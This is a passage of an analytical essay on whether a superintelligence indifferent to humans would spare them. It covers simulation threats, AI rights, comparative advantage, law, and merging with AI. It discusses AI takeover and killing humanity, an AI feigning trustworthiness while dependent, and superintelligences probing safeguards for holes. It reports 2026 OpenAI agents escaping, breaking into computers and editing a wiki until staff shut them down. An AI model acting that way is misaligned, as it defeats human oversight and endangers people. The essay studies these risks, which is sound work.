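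Some proposals don't require any contact between the parties. In acausal trade, each party predicts what the other would do and acts on that prediction. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), is that an agent should help distant agents who reason as it does, because its choice is evidence of what they will choose. Christiano thinks arguments like these are quite strong when so little is at stake. Soares said that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

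### Doubt about being in a simulation

An AI might spare people because it suspects that somebody is watching. Rolf Nelson proposed a version of this idea in 2007, and Bostrom briefly discussed it as "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book. Matolcsi develops the idea in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024).

Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and comes to control much of the universe, it should run many simulations of civilisations on the verge of building AI, realistic enough to fool a young AI that has just taken over. The simulators would stop any AI that harms the simulated humans and give it at best a server to run on. If an AI instead permanently commits to leaving the humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. The AI has to make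 this commitment before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real.

An AI that takes over our world can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability that it is. If it wants as many planets as possible, sparing Earth gains it ten planets with probability *p* and loses it one with probability 1 − *p*. It should spare Earth if

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

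One planet would not compensate the AI if sparing people also delayed its expansion. On the rough figures above, a month's delay would lose it one galaxy out of a hundred billion. The simulators would then have to offer galaxies too. They might still be able to do that, because ten galaxies would be only a ten-billionth of what they owned.

Soares has objected to many schemes of this sort. He saw no particular reason to expect that whoever ran a simulation would reward an AI for being nice to humans. Matolcsi answers that the people most likely to simulate Earth at this point in its history are humanity's descendants, and that some of them would want to protect people like their ancestors. He wrote his essay partly so that an AI could read it and learn that at least one human intended to give such a reward.

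Soares also thinks that humanity's failure may be close to inevitable. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, history keeps branching, and the hope is that humans in branches where alignment succeeded will trade some of their resources for the survival of humans in branches where it failed. Soares imagined that we are 75 lucky coin tosses away from success. Only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4×10²², would then succeed. If the survivors controlled a hundred billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, they would have 10²² stars, which is less than one for each failed branch. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are nearly that bad. He adds that one could count the branches from 200 years ago, when more was still undecided.

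Soares also objected that the survivors wouldn't know what to give the AI, since the AI in one branch would want paperclips and the AI in another would want giant gold obelisks. Simulations avoid this problem because the AI can do what it likes with its planets. Another of his objections was that a successful civilisation would have better uses for its resources. This objection is weak if individuals control any resources of their own, because a few willing people could provide enough.

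Matolcsi's proposal is coherent, and according to him Soares grudgingly accepted that something like it might work. But it requires a lot of the AI, which must bind itself permanently while it is still fairly ignorant, assign a substantial probability to being in a simulation, and guess correctly that the simulators want it to spare people. Humans who take the simulation hypothesis seriously rarely change their plans because of it, and an AI that cared only about the world it could observe might not change its plans either.

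### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers a more general form of outside influence, that of a "cosmic host", meaning whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale, such as galactic civilisations, simulators, other superintelligences or a god. He thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways it could: we may be in a simulation, the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or some religion may be true.

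The host might influence places it can't reach by controlling things that a distant agent cares about, and treating them well or badly depending on how it predicts the agent will behave. It might also have norms, much as countries do. A new superintelligence would be better than we are at working out these norms, and Bostrom expects it to follow them as far as doing so is in its interest. It would follow them for moral reasons only if it had moral motives of its own.

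If the norms protect weak civilisations, an indifferent AI would have a selfish reason to leave us alone. Bostrom does not argue that they do, and parts of his manuscript give reasons to doubt it. He suggests that the host may want us to build superintelligence, and tentatively ranks delays in helping people now alive among the host's less important concerns. He also raises the possibility that nearly all misaligned AIs would have the same goal. If the host consisted mostly of such AIs, it might prefer ours to be misaligned too.

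*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens would want and whether their thinking would converge. Without knowing what the host's norms are, we can't tell whether the host would raise or lower our chances of survival.

### Survival and a good future

An AI with a slight concern for humans would try to satisfy it with as few resources as possible. In Greenblatt's notes, protecting Earth's environment is the option that uses the most, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in a shelter while industry boils the oceans would take less, and running copies of their minds on computers might take a trillionth or less. An AI might care enough to run the copies but not enough to maintain the shelter, let alone protect Earth's environment.

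In all three cases humans lose control of their future. The terms Matolcsi offers a simulated AI are unusually generous to people, since the AI would have to give them freedom on Earth, children and the chance to improve things. Even so, he calls the loss of the rest of the universe a huge tragedy if more resources allow proportionally more good.

Soares cares mainly about that loss, and said he hadn't thought much about whether people would end up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or nowhere at all. A critic replied in the comments on his essay that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. The critic argued that if near-certain death is false, predicting it is like telling the public that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, though he considered adding a footnote about the issue.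 He saw no plausible future for humanity without something he would plainly call death, and he thought most people would also call it death to have their bodies destroyed and their minds stored for later.

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He thinks this is frightening enough, and that people who insist on 100 per cent get drawn into arguments where they look unreasonable.

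## Max More's reply that a superintelligence must work through the human economy

An AI that depended on people would have a reason to keep them alive even if it didn't care about them. Max More, a philosopher and leading advocate of transhumanism, has argued since 1998 that even a superintelligence would depend on people for quite some time. He first argued this in a short comment on Vinge's essay, in the same collection as Bostrom's remark about park benches.

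### A surge instead of a singularity

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might transform the world within a month or two, or even a day or two. More doubted two steps in this story. The first was from human-level AI to superintelligence. He was sure human-level AI would come, but he thought running it faster would not make it much cleverer, just as a very fast-thinking dog still couldn't play chess. The world already contains a great deal of human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists haven't worked out how to make anybody much smarter, and More saw no reason why AIs of the same level should do better. They would need fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and would have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

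Waiting limits how much a fast mind can achieve. If a share *w* of a project consists of waiting for experiments, and an AI does the rest *s* times faster than people, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people finishes only about twice as soon, compared with about ten times as soon if waiting takes up a tenth of the time. More's first doubt is therefore strongest in fields such as medicine, where cells and patients respond slowly, and weakest in fields where experiments run on computers.

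More also doubted the step from superintelligence to a transformed world. He wrote that a superintelligence would need "plenty of money and the cooperation of others" to change the world drastically. It would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone could see much improvement in productivity, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. One superintelligence, or a few, would make little difference to the economy as a whole. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Change would become much faster than people were used to, but the old rules would not all disappear overnight.

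More thought physical changes would take time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence did. This exception matters because Yudkowsky's line about atoms concerned an AI that had already mastered nanotechnology, so part of their disagreement is about which invention comes first.

Economists have generally sympathized with More's first doubt. Robin Hanson, commenting on Vinge in the same collection, noted that engineers had been getting better tools for decades, but progress in computer chips had not accelerated because the design problems had become harder too. In *Fund UberTool?* he describes how companies' tools help improve one another, sometimes in quick bursts that usually end soon. He counts at most three great exceptions in human history. Thorstad (2022) similarly concludes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for runaway self-improvement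 rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

### An AI that needs people without caring about them

More disputes premise 4, the claim that a superintelligence can take what is useful to it whether or not people object. Even if he is right, premise 1 could still be true. Having to work through the human economy would not make a superintelligence care about people, just as having to pay his workers does not make a factory owner care about them.

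An AI spares people if the weight it gives them plus the benefit it gets from them exceeds what it gives up by letting them live. More's argument implies that the benefit is large. But that benefit lasts only until the AI has a more efficient way to do what people do for it, and an indifferent AI would have good reason to look for one.

An AI could also need some people's cooperation without needing humanity's consent. If it had money, it could order a robot factory from one firm, a power station from another and a mine from a third, and each firm would be glad of the business. Nobody involved would have to want a world in which machines could manage without human workers, or even realise they were helping to build one.

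An AI's dependence on people would mainly give them more time. While it needed them, they could cut off its money, parts or electricity if they saw that something was wrong. But they might not see it, because an AI in this position has a strong motive to look trustworthy.

### Brakes that wear out

More restated his view in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a dialogue with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. By then he was advising businesses on how to cope with change, and he had often seen expensive customer-management software fail because the company hadn't changed its procedures or its employees' incentives. He called psychology and culture "future shock absorbers", and noted that steel mills, electricity and the telephone had all taken decades to have widespread effects. He expected a "posthuman" era to arrive no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a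 best guess around the middle of the century. Kurzweil, whose estimate was 2045, pointed out that they might be only about five years apart.

In the same dialogue, More made concessions that limit how much protection his argument offers. He thought it "entirely possible" that superintelligence would arrive as a single runaway AI, but thought it more likely to grow out of networks of computers and their users, or out of closer links between human brains and machines. He guessed that the brakes might delay matters by only a couple of years, or perhaps 20. He also expected them to stop working once people fully understood thought, emotion and social life, and thought that events would follow Kurzweil's curves more closely as the Singularity approached. The brakes would therefore be weakest once a superintelligence existed, which is when they would have to fail for the extinction argument to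 hold.

More returned to the subject in a series of online essays in 2025, beginning with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and continuing with *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. He still argues that economic, organisational and psychological obstacles would slow a singularity. Customer software, for instance, is of little use until salespeople trust one another enough to share their leads. He now adds differences between national regulations as another obstacle.

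A reader of More's August essay doubted that technological change was speeding up. American productivity rose by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985, but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. Someone who appears to be More replied, agreeing that there was no trend towards faster growth and adding that AI might change this, but "so far we have seen no sign".

### How far AI depended on people in late 2026

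The absence of an economic surge is good evidence for More's account of how slowly firms absorb new technology. It is weaker evidence about an AI that acts for itself, because such an AI could pursue some of its goals without going through the salespeople and managers who slow the spread of a company's software.

More's doubts about research look much weaker than they did in 1998. By the end of 2026, AI agents had found better remedies for some training faults than human researchers had. Experiments on AI models run on computers, so the agents seldom had to wait for anyone. In AI research, *w* is fairly small, although large training runs still take time and need many chips.

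The OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 had no money and didn't ask for cooperation. They got computing power and network access by breaking in. A superintelligence could presumably do the same on a larger scale, then use those resources to earn or steal money for the things it couldn't get online.

But the escapes ended when staff shut the agents down, and the agents all ran on machines that people had built and were powering. Robots could do some factory and warehouse jobs by then, but people still ran the mines, repaired the power lines and maintained the chip plants. If everyone had died in December 2026, most power stations would have stopped within days or weeks, and the AI systems would have stopped with them. An AI that wanted to keep running therefore had a very strong reason not to kill everyone.

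More's point about this physical dependence has held up better than the rest of his reply. The dependence would end once machines could mine, manufacture, generate power and repair one another without human help. Companies are working towards all of these because they would be profitable, and More's argument gives no reason to expect the companies to stop before they succeed.

### What comparative advantage promises

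In 2023, More added an economic argument that might apply even after machines could do everything better than people. According to Lincoln Cannon's summary in *AI Apocalypse* (2023), More's essay *Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress* appealed to comparative advantage as an incentive for AIs to cooperate with humans. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain by trading even if one of them is better at every kind of work. The gains come from differences in how much of one thing each has to give up to make another.

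Suppose an AI's robots and human workers can both make machine parts and carry out repairs:

| One day's work | Parts, if it makes only parts | Repairs, if it does only repairs | Parts given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a robot | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| By a person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot is a thousand times better than a person at making parts and a hundred times better at repairs. But a repair takes the robot as long as making ten parts, while it takes a person only as long as making one. If the AI gives people five parts per repair, both sides gain. A worker ends the day with five parts instead of one, and the AI gives up five parts for a repair instead of the ten its robot could have made in that time.

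However, people also need land to live on and grow food. Suppose one person needs one plot, and the AI could cover that plot with solar panels and machines and get 50 extra parts a day from it, after all its other expenses. It will pay up to 50 parts a day for the plot. It will never pay more than ten for a repair, because above that price it would use a robot. A worker who rents the plot has to find 50 parts a day but can't earn more than ten, so the worker starves even though the trade still benefits both sides.

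Technical progress makes this worse. If the robots become twice as good at both jobs, a repair still takes ten parts' worth of a robot's time, so the highest possible wage stays at ten parts, but the plot is now worth about 100 parts. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

The gap in the example is plausible. The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. If half the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere reaches the ground, and solar panels turn a fifth of it into electricity, that much land could supply about 65 kilowatts. The person it feeds uses about a tenth of a kilowatt. A server with eight advanced AI chips draws roughly ten kilowatts, so the land could power six servers. Once six servers and the robots they control could produce much more than one worker, people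 would find it hard to match the AI's bid for the land.

Someone who owned two plots of land, however, could live on one and rent out the other for 50 parts a day, five times the highest possible wage. They wouldn't need any skill, but their income would depend on the AI respecting their ownership. The principle of comparative advantage can't show whether the AI would do so, because it describes only what two parties gain if they trade. It leaves out the possibility that one could take the other's land or force the other to work.

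According to Cannon, More also argued that even if humans had no comparative advantage, there would probably be many AIs with conflicting goals, so fears of a single all-powerful one were greatly exaggerated. (Strictly speaking, people would have a comparative advantage unless the two ratios in the last column were equal, but it might be worth too little.) Several AIs competing for repair workers would push wages up towards ten parts, which is better than five, but they would also compete for the land and push its rent up to 50. Rivalry might stop any one AI from taking over, and people might play the rivals off against each other, but this would protect people only if at least one strong AI gained something by defending them.

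### Whether people are like ants

"We don't trade with ants" is a common retort to hopes of this kind. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, examined it in an essay of the same name. The retort isn't very good if it rests on the weakness of ants, because ants could be useful to us. They can work in cracks too small for human hands, and many householders would gladly put out sugar every day in exchange for ants staying out of the kitchen. Nobody makes this deal because we can't explain it to ants, and they couldn't promise to keep it.

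Humans would be much better placed than ants to bargain with an AI, because people can understand an offer and make and keep promises, and an AI trained on human writing could easily talk to them. The AI could also ask for things only people can give, such as their agreement not to build a rival.

But being able to talk has not always protected the weak from the strong. Conquerors have often understood their victims well and taken their land anyway. A householder who could talk to ants could bargain with them, but might still pave over their nest to build a garage unless they could offer something worth more than the land, or were protected by a law that the householder had reason to obey.

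### Law instead of shared values

Hanson has long argued that it is better to rely on law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he writes that "what matters most is that we all share a mutually acceptable law". He thinks people should tolerate a wide range of values in robots that are capable and law-abiding. A passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* compares the era of vastly superior robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell and mostly want the locals to respect property. Hanson expects that in a vast, rich universe, humanity's "retirement income" would buy it a comfortable place, though not a central one.

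Unlike comparative advantage, this proposal does not depend on human wages. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson traces much of the worry about robots with different values to an ancient fear of strangers. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people who looked and acted like them. Over the last few thousand years, people have developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which keep the peace between very different people. Strangers have to be similar enough to use these methods, but they don't have to share the same aims.

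The income could be enough even if it were extremely small. Humanity's present energy use is about a twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output, so in an economy that used the whole output, people would need only a minute share of the property to live as they do now.

It would still have to be safe from confiscation, and *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues from history that owning capital is a poor way to keep control when the economy changes. Before the industrial revolution, capital was mostly farmland. The revolution created factories, supply chains and infrastructure almost from nothing, and the old landowners didn't automatically own them. Human owners of today's companies might be left behind in the same way. The comparison is more worrying for anyone who wants people to stay in charge than for Hanson, whose pensioners need only enough to live on. Many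 landowners kept their estates even as they lost their dominance, and in the example above land becomes more valuable.

Hanson's proposal has a more serious gap. He makes the outcome depend on whether robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with us. AIs of similar strength would have good reason to respect one another's property, since each could harm the others, but they could do this under a law that left humans out. European settlers in North America kept careful records of who owned which farm, often on land they had taken from people whose ownership they didn't recognise. It would be in the AIs' interest to include humans if excluding them set a dangerous precedent, for example because each AI feared that it too would one day be the weakest. This is possible, but a rule protecting "all AIs" would address that fear just as well as one protecting everybody.

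Developers could also try to build AIs that want to obey the law. A reader of Hanson's essay asked why people who can build machines that value obeying the law would not also give them other good values. If training doesn't reliably instil concern for people, it may not reliably instil respect for their property either. Hanson could reply that respect for law is easier to specify and check. That seems plausible for ordinary crimes, but less plausible for a superintelligence that could find a lawful way to get almost anything, or have the law changed.

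### Giving AIs rights in order to protect people

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein develop a version of this idea for AI with roughly human abilities. They assume that such systems will by default have goals that people don't want them to have, which puts the two sides in strategic competition. Using formal models, they argue that this competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

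Made-up numbers show the structure. In each cell, the humans' payoff comes first and the AI's second:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the humans don't attack, the AI gets 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the humans do attack, the AI gets 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI should therefore attack in either case, and so should the humans, who might do so by permanently switching it off. Each side then gets 1, when both could have gotten 3 by not attacking.

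Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. At present, an AI can't be sure of keeping anything that people promise it. With these rights, the two sides could make many small exchanges over a long period, and war would end them. Suppose this trade is worth 2 to each side. Mutual peace then gives each side 5, more than the 4 from a surprise attack, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. A side that expects an attack should still attack, so peace also requires some trust. Salib and Goldstein compare this with how economic ties tend to discourage war between countries.

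The case for the proposal is based on human safety, not the welfare of AIs. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one the law gives some animals, would do little to prevent conflict, because it would give an AI nothing to trade with. In their commentary for LawAI, they point out that the law already gives contract and property rights to other powerful nonhuman agents, such as corporations and nation-states.

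For AIs that need people, this seems sensible. It gives an AI with strange goals a peaceful way to pursue them, and an AI that owns something has something to lose in court. But it works only while the AI's gain from trade is large enough compared with what it could gain by attack or theft, and comparative advantage guarantees only that the gain from trade is above zero. If human work becomes so unimportant that trade is worth only 0.5 to the AI, the AI gets 3.5 from peace and still gets 4 from a successful surprise attack. In the robot example, the AI gains five parts a day by trading with a person and could gain 50 by taking that person's plot.

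Property rights could also let AIs push people out without breaking any law. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes the economic case for such rights, citing economists' estimates that AI workers could speed up progress on the scale of a new industrial revolution. The people of 2025 might then look as poor to people in 2100 as the people of 1800 did to people in 1975. But an AI that can own property can buy farmland and outbid every tenant. Ordinary people's share of the new wealth would depend on what they owned, or on what governments taxed and redistributed.

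The hope that humans and AIs can live together by trading remains popular among transhumanists. On January 9, 2026, More debated Yudkowsky on an online panel held by the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. The other panellists were the futurist Anders Sandberg and the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a sympathetic account of the event, describes alignment as a relationship in which people and AIs should coexist peacefully through trade and mutual concessions, and warns that AIs treated as slaves will find ways to free themselves. Vita-More remarked that the four panellists were good people who had known each other for decades and still weren't aligned. But they were also about equally powerful and needed much the same world to live in, which makes getting along much easier.

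### The lives that delay would cost

More's other main argument is that going slowly is dangerous too. At the panel, he pointed out that everyone now alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI could help prevent ageing. He had similarly ended his dialogue with Kurzweil by hoping that his own forecasts were too slow. When thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, he called the idea terrible, partly because it would hold back medical research and efforts to extend human life.

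Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a similar comparison. It puts deaths from disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 a day if people forgo superintelligence, and describes the choice as one between risky paths.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 31 million people would die during a six-month pause, or just under 0.4 per cent of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is very generous to More's side, the pause would save more of the people now living than it lost, provided that it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points. A 20-year delay would have to reduce that chance by about 15 points. Including future generations would make a delay easier to justify, because extinction would prevent all of them from being born.

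So the case against a short pause depends mainly on whether it would make anyone safer. Max More thought it would not. He expected countries such as China and Russia to ignore it, and worried that computing hardware would pile up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in progress when it ended. If he is right, 31 million deaths would be a terrible loss with no benefit. But this is a judgement about one policy, and it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be any less dangerous.

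The futurist David Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied to More's second essay of that year, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. Wood shares More's hope of enormous benefits, and compares the future to a lush valley on the far side of a dangerous river. He complains that More offers a choice between staying put and rushing in, when travellers could also look for a better crossing or build a bridge. More answered in the comments that he had never proposed going without safety measures, and that several of the measures in his essay would slow AI down.

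More and Wood also disagreed about whether to multiply or add probabilities. In his essay, More borrowed a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan, including that the AI is agentic, uncontrollable, unique, deceptive and able to improve itself, and said that all of them must hold for AI to be a catastrophe. If each has a 50 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all eight is 0.4 per cent. Wood objected that AI could go wrong in many separate ways, through bad design, hacking, an unexpected environment or a clash with other AIs, and that their chances add up. More admitted that he had been uneasy about multiplying. He said he had ended up treating the conditions as obstacles to one particular scenario, and agreed that adding made sense for the full range of risks.

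Both seem to accept, correctly, that we should multiply the probabilities of the steps in a single story and add the probabilities of separate stories. But the list also includes conditions that the story about indifference doesn't require. The AI doesn't have to be unique, because an economy of AIs could use up what people live on, and it doesn't have to deceive anyone if it is strong enough to act openly.

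Wood's last objection was about regulation: he would let people learn by trial and error where mistakes do only local harm, but take much more care where a mistake could ruin everyone. Max More distrusts any central agency for AI. He cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example of the damage such bodies do, and warns that industries tend to capture their regulators. He prefers to hold the makers and users of AI responsible through liability, contracts and insurance. These can work well for accidents that leave victims to compensate, and a developer who has to pay for small disasters may learn enough to avoid a larger one. But they are a poor deterrent to extinction, because there would be no courts or insurers left to make the developer pay.

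At the 2026 panel, Yudkowsky's opponents favoured what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes. If each of three safeguards misses one danger in ten, and they fail independently, only one danger in a thousand gets past them all. Mindplex contrasts this with Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. The model suits accidents because they aren't aimed at the holes, but a superintelligence that wanted to get through would look for holes that lined up.

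## Kurzweil, Goertzel and Hibbard on AI inheriting human values

Max More expects people and AIs to live side by side and trade. In a 2002 dialogue with More, Ray Kurzweil expected people and AIs to merge. He objected to More's phrase "the remaining human future". He preferred to call the world after the Singularity "post biological", and expected it to still be human and "infused with (our better) human values". But he added that this was something "we need to strive for".

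Kurzweil has kept to this view ever since. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that AI would become part of people's bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us". He repeats the claim in almost the same words in *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), an article adapted from his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

The slogan combines three arguments. Engineers will copy AI from human brains and culture, so it will inherit human values. People will merge with AI, so there will be no separate machine to be indifferent to them. And AI will be in so many people's hands that its effects will reflect what humanity as a whole wants.

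### Copying the human brain

In 2002, Kurzweil estimated that a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection makes 200 calculations a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing power by about 2023. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which means working out how each part does its job and building a machine that does it the same way. He thought engineers had already done this for at least two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and expected them to finish by 2029. This was his evidence that at least one route to human-level AI existed, though he didn't consider it the only one.

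An accurate copy of a kind person's whole brain would presumably be kind too, which would cast doubt on premise 2. But reverse engineering lets engineers choose what to copy. Aircraft designers learnt from birds' wings without copying birds' instincts. A company that wanted a tireless researcher could copy whatever makes people good at science without copying what makes them miss their children. Copying everything wouldn't be safe either, since some very intelligent people have used their power to murder millions. Kurzweil half admits this with the qualifier "(our better)". Someone would have to decide which human values were the better ones and make sure the machine got those.

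*Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on Kurzweil's website, correctly predicted that programmers would create AI well before scanners could map a brain neuron by neuron. Engineers borrowed the general idea of a network of neurons but trained their networks on human writing instead of copying a brain, so today's models inherit from human culture rather than human biology.

This partly supports Kurzweil's argument, because writing records people's moral views along with their skills. But it also records the speeches of villains, and developers still have to choose which character a model takes on.

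Kurzweil often makes his point by saying that AI doesn't come from Mars. In 2017 he told an audience that it is "not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars", according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. He was still mentioning Mars in a Barcelona talk in March 2025, transcribed in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*. He is right that AI comes from humans, but humans also make plenty of things that are bad for them, such as landmines.

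### Merging with AI

Kurzweil predicts that AI will match people at everything by 2029. In the 2030s, he expects devices in the brain to connect people to AI so smoothly that they won't know whether an answer came from their own neurons or the machine. He predicts that human thinking will be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s, and that by 2045 people will be a million times more intelligent than they are now. He still expected this in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

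Even if all of Kurzweil's dates are right, AI as capable as the best humans will exist for some years before anybody has merged with it, so merging can't protect people during those years. In an October 2024 interview, also in LifeArchitect's collection, Kurzweil said that self-improving AI would not cause an explosion of intelligence, and that progress would be exponential but not sudden. Goertzel (2015), in a review also called *Superintelligence*, accepts that human-level AI could arrive as soon as Kurzweil predicts, but expects the Singularity to follow in much less than the 16 years that Kurzweil allows. If Goertzel is right, superintelligence could arrive before the brain devices.

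So far, AI that acts on its own is well ahead of technology for merging people with AI. OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies' computers by the summer of 2026. In the 2024 interview, Kurzweil's example of progress on brain devices was two paralysed patients who could control a computer through an implant, and he admitted that this is not like having access to your own mind. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense in September 2026. The startup's device would avoid surgery by having people snort nanoparticles.

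Merging would also leave the human brain doing very little of the thinking. If an enhanced person thinks a million times as much as a brain can alone, the brain does a millionth of the thinking, equivalent to less than a tenth of a second out of each day. In 2002 Kurzweil expected nonbiological intelligence to be many trillions of times more powerful than biological intelligence by the middle of the century, which would make the brain's share less than a trillionth.

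A small part of a mind can still direct the rest, though. Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that our ancestors gained extra neocortex, the brain's outer layer, about two million years ago, and that people will now add more of it in the cloud. The older parts of the brain went on making people hungry, frightened and fond of their children, and much of what the neocortex does serves those feelings. An artificial addition might serve them too. But the brain's arrangement evolved over a very long time, and the animals in which it failed left few descendants. Engineers building a brain device would face the alignment problem again, because they would have to make a far more capable system keep serving the aims of a much weaker one.

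Kurzweil comes close to conceding this in his 2024 article. He asks where human decision-making will be when people's thoughts mostly use nonbiological systems, but doesn't answer. He writes that people should work on making AI safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing instead of relying on an "unstable distinction between humans and AI".

Some people will be unable to merge with AI, or won't want to. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, responded to the claim that AI "will be us" by asking "But which of us?" His answer, in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, was the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else later "if they allow it". Unenhanced people would then depend on the goodwill of enhanced ones. This is better than depending on an indifferent machine, because enhanced people would at least begin with unenhanced friends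 and relatives. But if nearly all of enhanced people's thinking soon took place in machines, their goodwill would be only as reliable as the machines' alignment.

### Putting AI in many hands

Kurzweil argued in 2005 that an open free market was the best way to make AI embody human values, and he opposed secretive government programmes to control it. In 2017 he recommended making data and algorithms open source. He ended his 2024 article by urging people to work towards a world in which AI's powers are "broadly distributed".

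Spreading AI widely would make it harder for one group to rule everyone else, but it would do much less to protect people from AIs that are indifferent to them. If a billion people each have an AI that does what its owner wants, no small group is in charge. This assumes that the AIs do what their owners want, and having more AIs doesn't help if none of them cares about people.

Even a few AIs that cared about people might help. Suppose 1,000 AIs share the world, and each has a 1 per cent chance of caring about people. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one cares is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996 per cent, and that one might be able to bargain with the others for humanity's survival. But the AIs could all be copies of a few models, even if each had a different owner. If there were only three different models, the probability would fall to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent.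 Even that may be too high, because companies train their models in similar ways on much the same text.

The same calculation applies to danger. If each of 1,000 developers had an independent 1 per cent chance of releasing an AI that could kill everyone, at least one of them almost certainly would. So the case for wide distribution depends on whether a good AI can protect people from a bad one. Kurzweil expects AI to improve defences as well as threats. That may be true of hacking and disease, but a defence against an industry that uses up land and heats the planet is harder to imagine.

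Kurzweil also argues that the market will keep AI beneficial, because people will build it to solve real human problems and buyers must accept each step towards superintelligence. This should work for faults that buyers notice and dislike, but it works less well when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, as it did on the owners of the coding wiki that OpenAI's agents edited. Hibbard objected more broadly that Kurzweil's reasoning would also justify leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since "we" build and control those too.

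### What Kurzweil concedes

Kurzweil has never claimed that good outcomes are guaranteed. *RE: Kurzweil reviewed in the Wall Street Journal*, a 2005 message to the SL4 mailing list, quotes him as writing in *The Singularity Is Near* that there is no "purely technical strategy" against dangerous strong AI, his term for AI that at least matches human intelligence. An AI may well find a way round a safeguard designed by engineers less intelligent than it is. His alternative was to make the civilisation that produces AI as good as possible. He conceded elsewhere that this isn't foolproof, but called it "the best we can do".

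Despite its reassuring title, Kurzweil's *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence* was presented as advice on making AI safe. It appeared in December 2014 under the line "Two great thinkers see danger in AI. Here's how to make it safe," according to *Ray Kurzweil*, TIME's list of his articles for the magazine.

By 2024 Kurzweil's concessions were more specific. He wrote that people could not fully understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, even if it explained them, and that an arms race could lead countries to neglect alignment. He also recommended research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which tries to make an AI report all the relevant information it has, not just what it thinks people want to hear. The need for such research is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will simply be us.

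In Barcelona, an interviewer asked Kurzweil why he was so sure that superintelligence would not be hostile, and later whether people would keep control of it. He said he was "not totally optimistic", because superpowers might use AI to control people. But he was optimistic overall, partly because language models were making up false information less often. Greater accuracy, however, is useful to an AI whatever its goals are, even if its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

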